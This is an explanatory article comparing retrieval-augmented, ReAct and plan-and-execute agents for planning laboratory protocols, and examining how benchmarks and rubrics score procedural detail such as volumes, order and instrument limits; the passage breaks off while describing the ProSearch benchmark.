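# Retrieval-augmented generation, ReAct and plan-and-execute agents in scientific planning, compared on procedural detail

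## Laboratory protocols and the agents that plan them

A laboratory protocol is a set of written instructions for an experimental procedure, covering what to use, how much, in what order and under what conditions. Some protocols describe simple tasks, such as changing the liquid that cells grow in. For a longer example, *Using semantics for representing experimental protocols*, a 2017 article, mentions a chromatin assay protocol with 90 steps that needs more than 30 reagents and 10 devices. Protocols are generally written in prose, like recipes, and assume the reader already knows how to work in a laboratory.

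Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models to plan experiments. Coscientist, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, planned chemical reactions and carried them out in a remotely operated laboratory. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a standard way to connect such systems to laboratory instruments, lists Coscientist among several systems that have made autonomous experiments practical.

Systems that plan laboratory protocols follow three main designs. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) writes from documents it has looked up, ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, and plan-and-execute lists the steps before carrying any of them out. A plan from any of the three can be fluent and make scientific sense but still be useless in the lab because a volume is missing or the wrong dish goes back into the incubator. The designs may miss different details, since each has different information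 available when it writes the plan.

### From aim to instrument code

An experiment usually starts as a one-sentence aim and becomes more specific in stages. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five layers: scientific intent, protocol, a standard operating procedure (SOP) for people, an SOP for devices, and instrument code. For most purposes, the two SOPs can be treated as one, leaving four stages.

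Colony PCR, for example, is a routine test of whether a bacterial colony carries the intended piece of DNA. PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to see. The aim is to know which colonies to keep. The protocol lists the steps, which are picking colonies, mixing the reaction, running the copying cycles and looking at the products on a gel. In the scheme of Jiang and colleagues, a protocol must include the biological logic, the history of each sample, the timing and the quality checks. The standard operating procedure (SOP) then specifies volumes, concentrations, tubes or plates, incubation conditions and acceptance thresholds, all of which must be feasible in the laboratory concerned. Instrument code specifies which slot on the robot's deck holds which rack, which well receives which sample, and which function in the vendor's software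 moves the liquid.

Turning a protocol into an SOP can add detail that people need to carry out the procedure. EPA (2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on writing SOPs, calls for enough detail that someone with limited experience but a basic understanding of the procedure can reproduce it unsupervised. It calls for an SOP even when a laboratory follows a published method, because that method may lack what people need to carry it out in-house. It also quotes a standard for water analysis that attributes much of the disagreement between laboratories to small adjustments that their shared method allows. The guidance accepts "protocols" as another name for SOPs, so a document with that title may belong to either stage.

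*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the experiments was described in enough detail for the team to write a complete protocol without asking the original authors. Seventeen needed only a few clarifications, while 39 needed what the team coded as strong or extreme ones. The missing details were mostly mundane, such as catalogue numbers, the density of the cells at a given step, or an injection volume. For 32% of the experiments, the original authors were no help or did not reply. Even after the team had filled the gaps and reviewers had approved the new protocols, 67% of them needed changes once laboratory work began.

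Those were research papers, not protocol-journal articles, so a dedicated protocol probably does better. But research papers make up much of what an agent finds in a literature search, and the search cannot return unpublished numbers.

Even instrument code does not fully determine what happens in an experiment. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the condition the software commands from the one the apparatus produces and the one the sensors measure. For example, a pipetting robot with a bubble in its tip can receive a correct command and still deliver too little liquid.

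### Kinds of procedural detail

Procedural detail here means whatever someone needs to carry out a protocol, not just understand it. Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018), in *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, read 530 protocols and drew up a checklist of 17 elements, ranging from the title and licence to pause points. Six broader categories are enough to distinguish the failures of planning agents: quantities and conditions, order and dependencies, the identity of samples and containers, instrument limits, criteria for stopping or continuing, and manual skill.

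Ordinary laboratory English is loosest about quantities and conditions, such as volumes, concentrations, temperatures and times. Giraldo and colleagues point to an instruction to keep samples "at room temperature until sample digestion", which gives neither an exact temperature nor a duration. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately create gaps like this to test software that repairs protocols. In one of their examples, 500 microlitres of PBS, a salt solution, becomes "an appropriate amount of buffer". A trained person may well cope with that wording, but a pump has to be given a specific volume.

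Order and dependencies cover more than the sequence of steps, because a step can rely on a state that an earlier step was supposed to create. Li and colleagues give the example of deleting the quenching step that comes before washing labelled cells. Another fault they describe is a protocol that prepares one number of samples and later supplies reagents for a different number. This mismatch is hard to spot because the two passages may be far apart and each makes sense on its own.

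Identity means which dish, bottle or well a step uses. Li and colleagues give the example of adding a blue dye to every occupied well, which is one instruction for a person but expands into 17 separate transfers, each with its own target. The container's material can also matter. Laboratory scientists consulted by Giraldo and colleagues reported bad experiences with protocols that omitted it, such as using the wrong material when the procedure specifically required glass, plastic or metal. Yet none of the nine journals whose author guidelines the team compared asked for a list of consumables.

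Protocols rarely state instrument limits, because the writer does not know what equipment the reader owns. A liquid handler, for example, has a minimum and maximum volume it can draw, deck positions that two racks cannot share, and plates that do not fit. Jiang and colleagues test generated code for such conflicts before accepting it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it unsafe to turn prose into robot commands without a check against equipment, inventory, units, physical constraints and safety rules. There is no standard way to give an agent this information. According to *LAP*, Coscientist has to read the vendor's documentation for each new instrument, and the chemistry agent ChemCrow depends on software wrappers that engineers write one tool at a time. When no available device can do a step, Li and colleagues' software leaves it to a person.

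Procedural detail also includes the criteria for stopping or continuing. In colony PCR, a colony goes on to sequencing if the gel shows a band of the expected length, while a band in the control that should contain no DNA means that the batch is contaminated. A protocol that specifies every volume and temperature but omits such criteria can leave its reader with no way to notice a failure. Journals do little to encourage authors to include them. Of the nine sets of guidelines that Giraldo and colleagues compared, two ask for critical steps and three mention pause points.

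Hand skill is the difficult case because much of it is never written down. The 2019 article *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* reports that laboratories commonly teach a protocol with both a text and practical guidance, and that the text alone causes problems when it relies on tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on in writing. According to *Replication After Collins*, the sociologist Harry Collins went further and held that some skills come only from experience or from watching somebody else.

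Many of the scientists in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of AI assistance with physical research tasks, doubted that AI could match people's tacit knowledge. One argued that planning a whole experiment depends on knowing the layout of the stations in one's own laboratory. This is a slightly odd example of tacit knowledge, since anyone could draw a floor plan. Some of what is called tacit knowledge is simply unwritten, and a laboratory could document it for an agent to read.

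Expert judgment may be harder to write down. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested models on real laboratory protocols and found that they did comparatively badly on tasks that require tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the best approach. This finding is based on an informal reading of the failures and concerns judgment rather than manual skill.

### Changing the medium every other day

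*BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic cell-culture system whose software turns protocol text into calls to 13 laboratory functions. One of its example protocols begins with the line "Medium is changed every other day". Medium is the nutrient liquid that cells live in, and someone has to replace it because the cells use it up. A person who has been looking after the dish all week needs no more detail than this line gives.

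The published action plan breaks the sentence into calls that remove the old medium, deliver LIF + 2i medium (a formulation for mouse stem cells) from a particular bottle, and return the same dish to the incubator. Hardly any of this detail is in the sentence itself. The name of the medium has to come from the surrounding protocol. The dish and the bottle keep the labels R23 and R8 from one call to the next, which is necessary to guarantee that the dish going into the incubator is the one that just received fresh medium. The order of the calls comes from knowing what changing a liquid involves.

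Neither the protocol nor the function catalogue gives a volume for the liquid to be added, so that field in the plan stays empty. The removal function does have a default, which is to take out all the liquid if the protocol gives no amount. A language model could easily supply a plausible volume, because its training text contains many medium changes, but nobody reading the plan could tell that the figure had no basis in the protocol. An empty field at least shows a person where to look. The catalogue also leaves scheduling to a higher level of the software, so the three calls describe one change of medium but not the instruction to repeat it "every other day".

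A plan can also get a detail wrong when the source supplies it. The plan from DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the two language models Qiu and colleagues tried on this task, contained all three operations but named MEF medium instead of LIF + 2i. A robot could complete every step of that plan and still feed the cells the wrong medium.

### Language models, agents and tools

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model run by software that lets it call tools and use the results. The model inside an agent is called its backbone model, and the same software can do well or badly in tests depending on the backbone.

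*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of scientific agents, describes four usual parts: a planner that divides up the task, a memory, an action space and a verifier that checks results. The action space is the set of things the agent can do, from web searches to instrument commands. Coscientist's planner had four commands, which searched the web, ran Python code, looked up documentation and started an experiment.

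The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests by the model to run a search, a program or an instrument function, with a field for each input the tool needs. In BioMARS 2.0, a call to transfer liquid has fields for the source, the destination, the volume and the wells. These fields keep the model from omitting the volume unnoticed, as it could in prose, but it can still fill a field with a guess.

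A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. The model can use only what is in that window or what it learned during training. If the volume for a medium change is in a supplementary file that the software never opened, the model can rely only on what it learned in training about usual practice.

### The three designs

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context window before the model writes its answer. The simplest version searches only once. Retrieval is meant to ensure that the numbers in the answer come from the retrieved passages rather than from what the model learned in training.

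ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is a loop in which the model writes a thought, takes one action, reads the result and starts again. Ren and colleagues describe this pattern as thought, action, observation. A search or an instrument reading late in the task can therefore still change what the model does next.

In a plan-and-execute agent, a planner first lists the steps and an executor then carries them out. The executor may be the same backbone model with different instructions. Some versions let the planner revise the list when a step fails, while others keep the original plan.

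When a retrieval-augmented, ReAct or plan-and-execute agent has to specify the volume of fresh medium, it can fall back on what its model learned in training. The three designs differ in what other information is available at that step.

| Design | What the model can draw on when it writes a quantity |
|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation | The request and the retrieved passages |
| ReAct | The request and the results of all tool calls so far that still fit in the context window, with the option of another search first |
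| Plan-and-execute: planner | The request and any documents supplied at the start, but no results, since no step has run |
| Plan-and-execute: executor | Its own step of the plan, and results from earlier steps if the software passes them on |

Few laboratory planning agents use only one of the three architectures. Ren and colleagues place Coscientist both among the planners that follow fixed instructions and among those that work from retrieved text. BioMARS 2.0 retrieves a source article, builds a structured plan from it, writes the protocol step by step and then applies fixed rules to check the order and the numbers. ProtoPilot, built by Jiang and colleagues, plans module by module using retrieved protocols, and can pause to ask the user which materials and instruments are available. When a combined system gets a volume right or wrong, one cannot tell from the output alone which component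 was responsible.

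## How procedural detail is measured

To compare the three designs, researchers have to score the plans each one produces. Most scoring methods compare a plan with a reference, usually a protocol that a scientist wrote for the same task. These methods measure very different things, and a plan can score well on one while lacking the volumes and times that someone would need to follow it.

### Shared wording

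BLEU and ROUGE measure how much a generated text overlaps with a reference text. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many short runs of words in the generated text also occur in the reference. ROUGE comes from automatic summarisation. Protocol studies usually report the ROUGE-L version, which uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

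Two sound protocols can share few words because the same laboratory action can be described in many ways. Suppose the reference for a medium change is "Remove the old medium and add 2 mL of fresh medium", and a colleague writes "Aspirate spent medium, then dispense 2 mL fresh medium". The sentences have 11 and 9 words and share five in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.50. A copy of the reference with 20 mL in place of 2 mL shares ten of its 11 words and scores 0.91.

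Models do make errors of this kind. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares general models with Thoth, a protocol-writing model trained for the study. When asked to scale a gel recipe down from 5 mL to 1 mL, ChatGPT-4o gave 5 microlitres of one reagent instead of 0.5, though its answer otherwise looked much like the correct one.

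Text similarity is a poor target for training as well as a poor test. When the same team trained a version of Thoth to maximise it, the model's BLEU score rose from 43.6 to 45.5, but the share of its protocols with the right number of steps fell from 53% to 44.5%, and its steps followed the reference order less closely.

In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) try to measure content more directly. They extract 64 keywords from each text and count the overlap, which shows whether the right reagents and equipment appear. They also compare whole steps, using a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two steps match if their similarity is at least 0.7. Step recall is the share of reference steps that have a match in the generated protocol, and step precision is the share of generated steps that have a match in the reference.

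Step recall shows when a protocol omits a washing step. It is much less likely to show a wrong amount, because it scores two sentences that differ only in a volume as nearly identical in meaning.

*BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that writes protocols and instrument code, combines several of these measures into one semantic score. Step recall makes up 40% of the score, keywords 30%, and the shares of the reference's verbs and numerical parameters that the protocol includes 15% each. A protocol with no numbers would directly lose only the 15% for numerical parameters. The comparison also pools numbers from the whole protocol, so a volume can count as present even if it belongs to the wrong reagent.

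### Checklists of parameters

A checklist measures detail more directly. To evaluate BioMARS 2.0, Qiu and colleagues wrote one for each task from the user's request and a source article, and scored every protocol for that task against it. Their rubric has five parts:

| Part | Maximum | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | 30 | Adds a weight for each required function that the protocol develops into a procedure, and subtracts 2 for each unrelated one |
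| Content accuracy | 30 | Subtracts 1, 2 or 4 points for each departure from the source |
| Experimental logic | 20 | Subtracts 1, 2 or 3 points for each fault in order, samples, branches or repetitions |
| Protocol structure | 10 | Adds up to 2 points for each of five features of the document |
| Procedural detail | 10 | Measures how many of the source's parameters the protocol keeps |

The detail score is the fraction of parameters a protocol retains in each checklist group that applies, averaged across those groups and multiplied by ten. For example, a protocol that keeps three of four parameters in one group, one of two in another and all four in a third has a mean fraction of 0.75 and a detail score of 7.5. Every group has the same weight, whatever its size. Counting all ten parameters together would give 8.0, because the protocol kept eight of them.

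The detail score covers the parameters of operations that the protocol describes, so a protocol that omits a whole operation loses points mainly for scope. A wrong volume lowers the accuracy score, because the rubric assigns each defect to one part only. A protocol that names every operation correctly but gives no amounts or times could lose only 10 points out of 100 for the omission, so the separate parts of the rubric are more informative about detail than the total.

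Qiu and colleagues use another rubric to score the calls their software makes from a protocol. Choosing the right operations is worth 30 points, with deductions for both missing and unjustified calls. If a medium change needs three calls and the plan has two of them and no others, it earns 24 of the 30. Filling in the known values is worth 25 points, handling the right objects 25, order 10, and dealing properly with unknown information 10. The total is expressed as a percentage of the points that apply to that step.

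The medium-change plan that named the wrong medium lost points awarded for known values. A plan can earn the last 10 points by leaving a volume empty when the source gives none. This is unusual among the scores here, because most comparisons with a reference give no credit for recognising that a value is missing.

### Instrument limits and correct settings

With instrument code, a program can check some details without a judge. Physical compliance is the extent to which the instructions stay within the limits of the instruments. Liu and colleagues calculate it for BioProAgent from a register of 22 laboratory devices:

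physical compliance = 1 − (0.2 × critical errors + 0.05 × warnings), with a minimum of 0

Five critical errors bring the score to zero. A critical error might be a centrifuge speed above the rotor's limit, or an instruction to add liquid to a sealed plate.

Parameter accuracy is meant to show whether the settings are right for the experiment. It is loosely the share of settings that match the reference, but in BioProAgent's evaluation it is a weighted score from an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Correct values count for 40% of the score, the presence of all expected operations for 30%, and the presence of all expected fields for 30%.

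If a PCR set-up calls for 2 microlitres of template DNA, code that transfers 20 microlitres has the wrong volume but causes no compliance error, because the register allows transfers from 0.5 to 1,000 microlitres. Very simple code has even fewer chances to break a rule, and a program that did nothing would have perfect compliance. When GPT-4o wrote code from a direct prompt, without an agent, it scored 0.995 on compliance and 0.295 on parameter accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to conservative code of low complexity.

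Correcting a compliance error does not necessarily produce the right setting. In one example, BioProAgent reduces a 15-minute spin from 25,000 g to 15,000 g, the rotor's maximum, without changing the time. This protects the centrifuge, but the weaker spin may not separate the sample in the same time.

The overall code score combines compliance and accuracy with two other checks:

code score = format compliance × (0.35 × order + 0.25 × parameter accuracy + 0.30 × physical compliance + 0.10 × valid instruments)

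Order measures how closely the generated sequence of operations matches the reference sequence. The valid instruments metric is the share of instrument labels that exist in the register. The rest of the score is multiplied by format compliance, so code that the machine cannot read scores close to zero.

With these weights, however, a program can score 0.90 overall even if every parameter value is wrong. This would happen if the format, operations, order and instruments were right, every field was filled in, and the wrong values were within limits. Parameter accuracy would then be 0.6, because the program would lose only the 40% given for correct values. The overall score is reasonable for comparing code in general, but assessing procedural detail requires the value score on its own.

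### Steps, order and meaning in the Thoth tests

Sun and colleagues break each protocol into steps, each with one action, the objects it applies to and its parameters. Their dataset, SciRecipe, has about 12,000 protocols in this form, and the separate test set has about 600 questions drawn from another 400 protocols. Models answer in the same form, so a program can compare the steps in an answer with the reference without an LLM judge.

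One score is the share of answers with exactly as many steps as the reference protocol. Another is the share with exactly the same sequence of actions. A more tolerant order score is twice the length of the longest series of actions common to the answer and the reference, divided by the total number of steps in both.

One of the paper's examples has the reference sequence harvest, lyse, centrifuge, quantify, which means collecting cells, breaking them open, spinning down the debris and measuring the protein. An answer that omits the centrifuge step gets 0.86 on the tolerant score, and one that includes all four steps but swaps the middle two gets 0.75. Neither answer matches the sequence exactly. In training, Thoth received full credit for order for the omission and none for the swap, because the training rule accepts omissions as long as the remaining steps are in order.

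The paper also defines an order score based on Kendall's tau, which normally compares the number of pairs in the right order with the number in the wrong order. But the paper's matching procedure discards out-of-order matches before the score is calculated. The score is therefore 1 if at least two actions match and 0 otherwise, so it is of little use for measuring order.

The meaning score is an average over the matched actions. Each matched action is scored on the overlap between the two lists of objects plus, if the objects are similar enough, half the overlap between the parameters. This score is reduced if the step is far from its place in the reference. Unmatched actions are left out of the average. When Thoth was trained without its penalties for step count and length, only 4% of its answers had the right number of steps, compared with 53% for the full version, but its meaning score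 was nearly the same (45.4 compared with 46.6).

Thoth came out best on the average of nine scores, four of which measure text overlap:

| Model | Average | Same number of steps (%) | Same sequence of actions (%) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoth | 52.10 | 53.00 | 25.50 | 46.60 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48.41 | 44.00 | 24.00 | 40.04 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 42.53 | 25.00 | 21.17 | 36.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, from which Thoth was trained | 34.32 | 24.33 | 11.17 | 28.89 |
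| GPT-5 | 32.84 | 18.79 | 11.35 | 27.79 |

GPT-5 probably does not know less about laboratory work than the older ChatGPT-4o, let alone the small Qwen3-8B. Sun and colleagues argue that models built for lengthy reasoning write procedures that are too complex for a laboratory, though they do not explain GPT-5's case specifically.

Their main example is an answer from Grok 4 about "fixing and staining" spheroids, small balls of cells. The reference has four steps, and Grok 4 gave 13. Much of the extra length comes from an antibody staining procedure. The question asked for staining, but the reference steps only wash the cells, remove the liquid, fix the cells and wash them again. An answer that included the requested staining would therefore have had the wrong number of steps.

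Grok 4 also got real details wrong, giving 30 minutes for fixation instead of 10 and leaving out the 500-microlitre volumes. But the question named the protocol without including its text, so the model had to recall that document or guess. A different fixation time could be an error in copying a source or a reasonable choice in writing a new procedure, and the score is the same in either case.

The metric depends heavily on matching the reference's form. Splitting one step into two lowers the exact scores, even if the bench work is the same. GPT-5 Chat, which the team used to construct SciRecipe, matched the reference's number of steps in only a quarter of its test answers. Thoth had an advantage because it was trained on protocols in the same format. Step count can't explain all of the differences in score, since GPT-5 was also 12 points behind ChatGPT-4o on meaning. That gap could come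 from wrong details, different names for the same objects or trouble with the required format. The average is weak evidence about which model would write the more usable protocol.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not capture dependencies between steps or the wider context of an experiment. A protocol could match every action and still fail because an earlier step did not prepare enough of a reagent.

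### Questions about protocols

Some benchmarks avoid comparing whole protocols by using questions with definite answers. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions from 2024, includes multiple-choice questions called ProtocolQA. Each one contains a protocol with a fault in it and a description of an unwanted result, and the model must choose the change that would fix the problem. Its successor, LABBench2, includes a separate test called ProtocolQA2, whose scores are not interchangeable with those from ProtocolQA.

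BioProBench has a wider range of tasks. Liu and colleagues built it from 26,933 protocols and tested ten general models on about 1,000 questions per task:

- **Question answering:** The model chooses a reagent amount, a parameter value or an instruction from several options, and states its confidence.
- **Step ordering:** The model puts shuffled steps back in order.
- **Error correction:** The model decides whether a step contains an error, such as an altered number.
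- **Protocol generation:** The model writes a protocol from key information taken from the source.
- **Protocol reasoning:** The model explains its reasoning before it finds an error or writes a protocol.

The best model on question answering in 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 70% of questions correctly. Models generally did better on questions about operations than on those about parameter values. In step ordering, the best model restored the full sequence in 52% of cases, although it usually put most pairs of steps in the right order. These models are well behind those of December 2026, but scoring operations and values separately is still useful because an overall accuracy figure would hide the difference between them.

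Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they supply the possible answers. A model that can pick 2 microlitres from a list may still leave the volume out when it writes the protocol itself, and a model that misses a question about one laboratory's unusual incubation time may still write a workable procedure. BioProBench's generation task is closer to real planning, but it provides the important information in advance, so it tests whether a model can assemble details more than whether it can find them or notice that they are missing.

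### LLM judges and expert agreement

An LLM judge can match "aspirate" and "remove" as synonyms, which makes it attractive for long protocols, but it can also miss a wrong number. In BioProBench's error-correction task, GPT-4o detected only 38% of the steps with errors, and GPT-4 Turbo 16%. A judge given the correct protocol has an easier task, but these results are a reason to test judges on altered quantities before relying on them to assess parameter accuracy.

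For BioProAgent, Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the scientific quality of protocols. The same model was also the agent's backbone, so its scores might have favored its own style. To check for this, they had GPT-4o and Kimi K2 rescore 640 of the outputs. Their scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.91 and 0.84, respectively, but all three models could miss the same problems. The models also differed in severity. For a version of the agent without its main control software, Gemini's mean score was 0.262 and GPT-4o's was 0.105. The check covered scientific quality but not the judge's scores for parameter accuracy in code.

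Jiang and colleagues compared an automated rubric with human opinion in their evaluation of ProtoPilot. Three laboratory scientists ranked the protocols that seven systems wrote for 34 requests, without knowing which system wrote each one. The scientists generally preferred the systems that scored higher on the rubric, with a rank correlation of 0.929.

The correlation is good evidence that the rubric can rank these seven systems roughly correctly, but much weaker evidence that the rubric can find a missing incubation time in a single protocol, because the correlation uses only one average per system. The scientists also disagreed with one another a good deal. Their Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.495, while three people ranking at random would average about 0.33.

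In the BioMARS 2.0 evaluation, experts reviewed scores that software had helped to prepare and confirmed the final figures. This can catch obvious mistakes, but seeing a proposed score may influence the reviewer. Qiu and colleagues note that their confidence intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not uncertainty about the evaluators. For BioProBench, five biologists with doctoral-level training checked every test item. Their checks support the quality of the questions and answers, but don't show whether step recall agrees with an expert's opinion of a protocol.

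### Which scores can support a claim of usability

Suppose a PCR protocol should specify 2 microlitres of template DNA. The scores would react quite differently to three possible changes:

| Score | The volume is missing | The volume is 20 microlitres | The protocol has a sound extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Small loss | Small loss | Small loss |
| BioProBench step recall | Probably no loss | Probably no loss | No loss |
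| BioMARS 2.0 rubric | Loss for detail | Loss for accuracy | No loss if the step is related to the task |
| Physical compliance | No loss unless a rule covers empty fields | No loss | No loss if the step is within limits |
| Parameter accuracy | Loss if the judge notices | Loss if the judge notices | Depends on the judge |
| Thoth's exact step count | No loss | No loss | Complete loss |

Only the BioMARS 2.0 rubric and parameter accuracy are designed to detect both faulty volumes, and both need a reference. They can support a claim that a protocol kept the details of its source. They can't establish that the protocol is usable if the source was incomplete, as the published papers in Errington and colleagues' replication project were.

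Checks on executable code test only whether the instrument software will accept the program, but they can detect failures that quality scores miss. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, general models scored between 77 and 86 out of 100 for their code, but no more than 35% of their programs passed these checks.

Showing that a protocol is usable at the bench requires running it there and checking a result that could reveal failure. In ProtoPilot's colony PCR, for example, all 24 colonies tested gave a DNA band of the expected length. This supports using that protocol with that equipment, but it does not establish that a person in another laboratory could follow the text without help.

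A later ProtoPilot experiment, which put assembled DNA into bacteria, failed at first. Colonies grew on the negative-control plate, and the other plates were too crowded to pick single colonies from. The system attributed these problems to inactive antibiotic and too much liquid on the plates. It revised the protocol to use fresh antibiotic plates and a smaller volume, and the second attempt worked.

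## How retrieval-augmented generation works and which details it loses

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and tested it on general-knowledge tasks, with Wikipedia as the source. Laboratory systems apply RAG to protocols and research papers. Procedural detail can go missing at any stage, from collecting the documents to writing the final text.

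### The method step by step

A basic RAG system has five stages:

1. Software splits each document into passages, called chunks.
2. It builds an index, which makes the chunks quick to search.
3. When a request arrives, it scores the chunks for relevance.
4. It selects the chunks with the best scores.
5. It adds them to the model's context window, and the model writes an answer.

*SpectraQuery* (Vangara, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for battery research that uses retrieval-augmented generation to search the literature, and also searches a database of measurements. The team split 50 documents into chunks of 1,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Neighbouring chunks overlapped by 150 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one would usually appear whole in the next. An embedding model turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.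 For each search, the software turns the query into a vector and retrieves the chunks with the most similar vectors. A language model writes the answer from these chunks and cites them.

### The formula

Lewis and colleagues treat the choice of passage as a matter of probability. Their basic formula is:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x,z)

Here x is the request, y is a possible answer and z is a passage. The sum covers only the k passages with the highest scores, and k was 5 or 10 in training. The first term, p(z|x), is the weight the search gives to a passage. The second, p(y|x,z), is the probability that the model writes this answer given the request and that passage. The overall probability of the answer is the sum of the products of these two terms across the k passages.

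Suppose a search for the amount of template DNA in a PCR finds two passages, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. If the model would write "2 microlitres" with probability 0.9 from the first passage and 0.2 from the second, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The weights come from the vectors:

p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

In this formula, d(z) is the vector for the passage and q(x) is the vector for the request. The dot is their inner product, which measures how similar they are. The weight does not depend on whether the passage states the required volume.

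A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens. Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of combining this product with the sum over passages:

RAG-Sequence: p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) × Π p(yᵢ|x, z, earlier tokens)

RAG-Token: p(y|x) ≈ Π [Σ p(z|x) × p(yᵢ|x, z, earlier tokens)]

RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the complete answer from each passage separately, then adds up these probabilities. RAG-Token adds up the probabilities across passages at every token, so different parts of an answer can come from different passages.

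This difference matters for protocols. Suppose a dish is incubated for 5 minutes at 37 °C in one passage and for 10 minutes at room temperature in another, and the two passages have equal weight. If the model copies faithfully from whichever passage it is using, RAG-Sequence gives each original procedure a probability of 0.5. RAG-Token can take the time from one passage and the temperature from the other. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25, so half of the answers describe an incubation found in neither passage.

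For other tasks, combining passages helps. RAG-Token did better than RAG-Sequence at writing *Jeopardy!* quiz-show questions, which often join two separate facts.

Recent systems generally do not calculate either sum. SpectraQuery, for example, puts all the selected passages into one prompt, and the model writes its answer from all of them. This lets the model compare passages, but no part of the calculation keeps the conditions of one protocol together.

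The model can also answer from memory, which is useful in a quiz but risky when the answer is a volume for a protocol. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

A single phrase can draw on both the retrieved documents and what the model learned in training. When the system wrote the title of a book, one document strongly influenced the first token, but the model then completed the title without depending on any particular document. The same might happen with standard laboratory phrases. A model that has begun to write incubator settings, for example, could finish with the usual figures even if the retrieved protocol uses unusual ones.

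### Text that never enters the collection

Some papers never state a value that a protocol needs, and others put it outside the main article. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe the main text of most research papers as a curated and incomplete account of the study. Supplementary files may contain the detailed methods, but these files have no standard format. The benchmark includes 125 questions, called SuppQA2, that require information from them.

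Many retrieval systems leave such files out. *EMBL AI LIBRARIAN* (2026) describes a life sciences search service that finds evidence through Europe PMC, a database with 11.9 million full-text articles. The service ignores figures and supplementary material and handles tables only as text. If a paper is behind a paywall, the service may have only the abstract, which is unlikely to include an incubation time or a pipetting volume.

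Limited access can have a large effect. For one test, the Librarian team started with 199 questions whose answers lay in the full text of particular papers. The software could fetch the right paper for only 91. For another 50, Europe PMC listed the full text, but not in a form the software could retrieve. The team tested only the 91 questions, which is a fair way to compare search methods but leaves out the access problem a working laboratory would have.

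### Splitting a value from its condition

The next risk is cutting documents into chunks. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of retrieval in chemistry, warns that fixed-length chunks can separate experimental conditions from their outcomes. In a cell-culture protocol, one chunk might end with the heading "Days 0–10" and the next begin with the oxygen level for those days. A search could then return the oxygen level without the days it applies to.

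Splitting text at sentence boundaries helps a little. *SciRet* (2026) compared splitting methods on a small scientific collection and found that chunks had clean boundaries 69.2% of the time when cut at a fixed number of characters and 85.4% of the time when made from windows of whole sentences. But a chunk of complete sentences can still lack the heading needed to interpret its numbers.

Larger chunks keep more context but make individual facts harder to find. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found almost no effect of chunk size when it pooled all types of query. But chunks of 128 tokens worked best for exam-style and fact-heavy queries, while complex research questions benefited from chunks of up to 2,048 tokens. Planning a protocol involves both kinds of query, since looking up how long one centrifuge spin lasts requires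 a single fact, while scheduling a month of medium changes requires a long stretch of the source.

### Keyword search and vector search

Keyword search looks for passages that contain the query's words. Its standard method is BM25, which *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes as matching words and weighting them by how often they occur. Keyword search is useful for exact terms, such as catalogue numbers, but a search for "spent medium" can miss a passage that says "used medium".

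Vector search can match different words with similar meanings. But passages about the same procedure may have similar vectors even if one specifies 2 mL and the other 20 mL.

The two methods often find different documents. *SciRet* reports an average overlap of 0.213 between their top ten results, measured as the number of shared documents divided by the number of distinct documents across the two lists. That is about three or four shared documents out of ten. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results.

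Whether keyword or vector search works better depends on the task. In a test of a research agent, *SAGE* (2026) found that keyword search did much better than vector search on questions with short answers, and that the gap was smaller on open-ended ones. On searches for protocols with particular conditions, *ProSearch* (Liang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that the best vector search scored twice as high as the keyword method BM25, though both did badly.

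### Passages that match only some of the conditions

ProSearch has 1,515 queries in six fields, including cell culture and organic synthesis. Each query sets three to five conditions. For example, a researcher might want a certain cell line grown at 37 °C, but not in DMEM, a common culture medium. A paragraph counts as relevant only if a single experimental set-up in it meets every condition.

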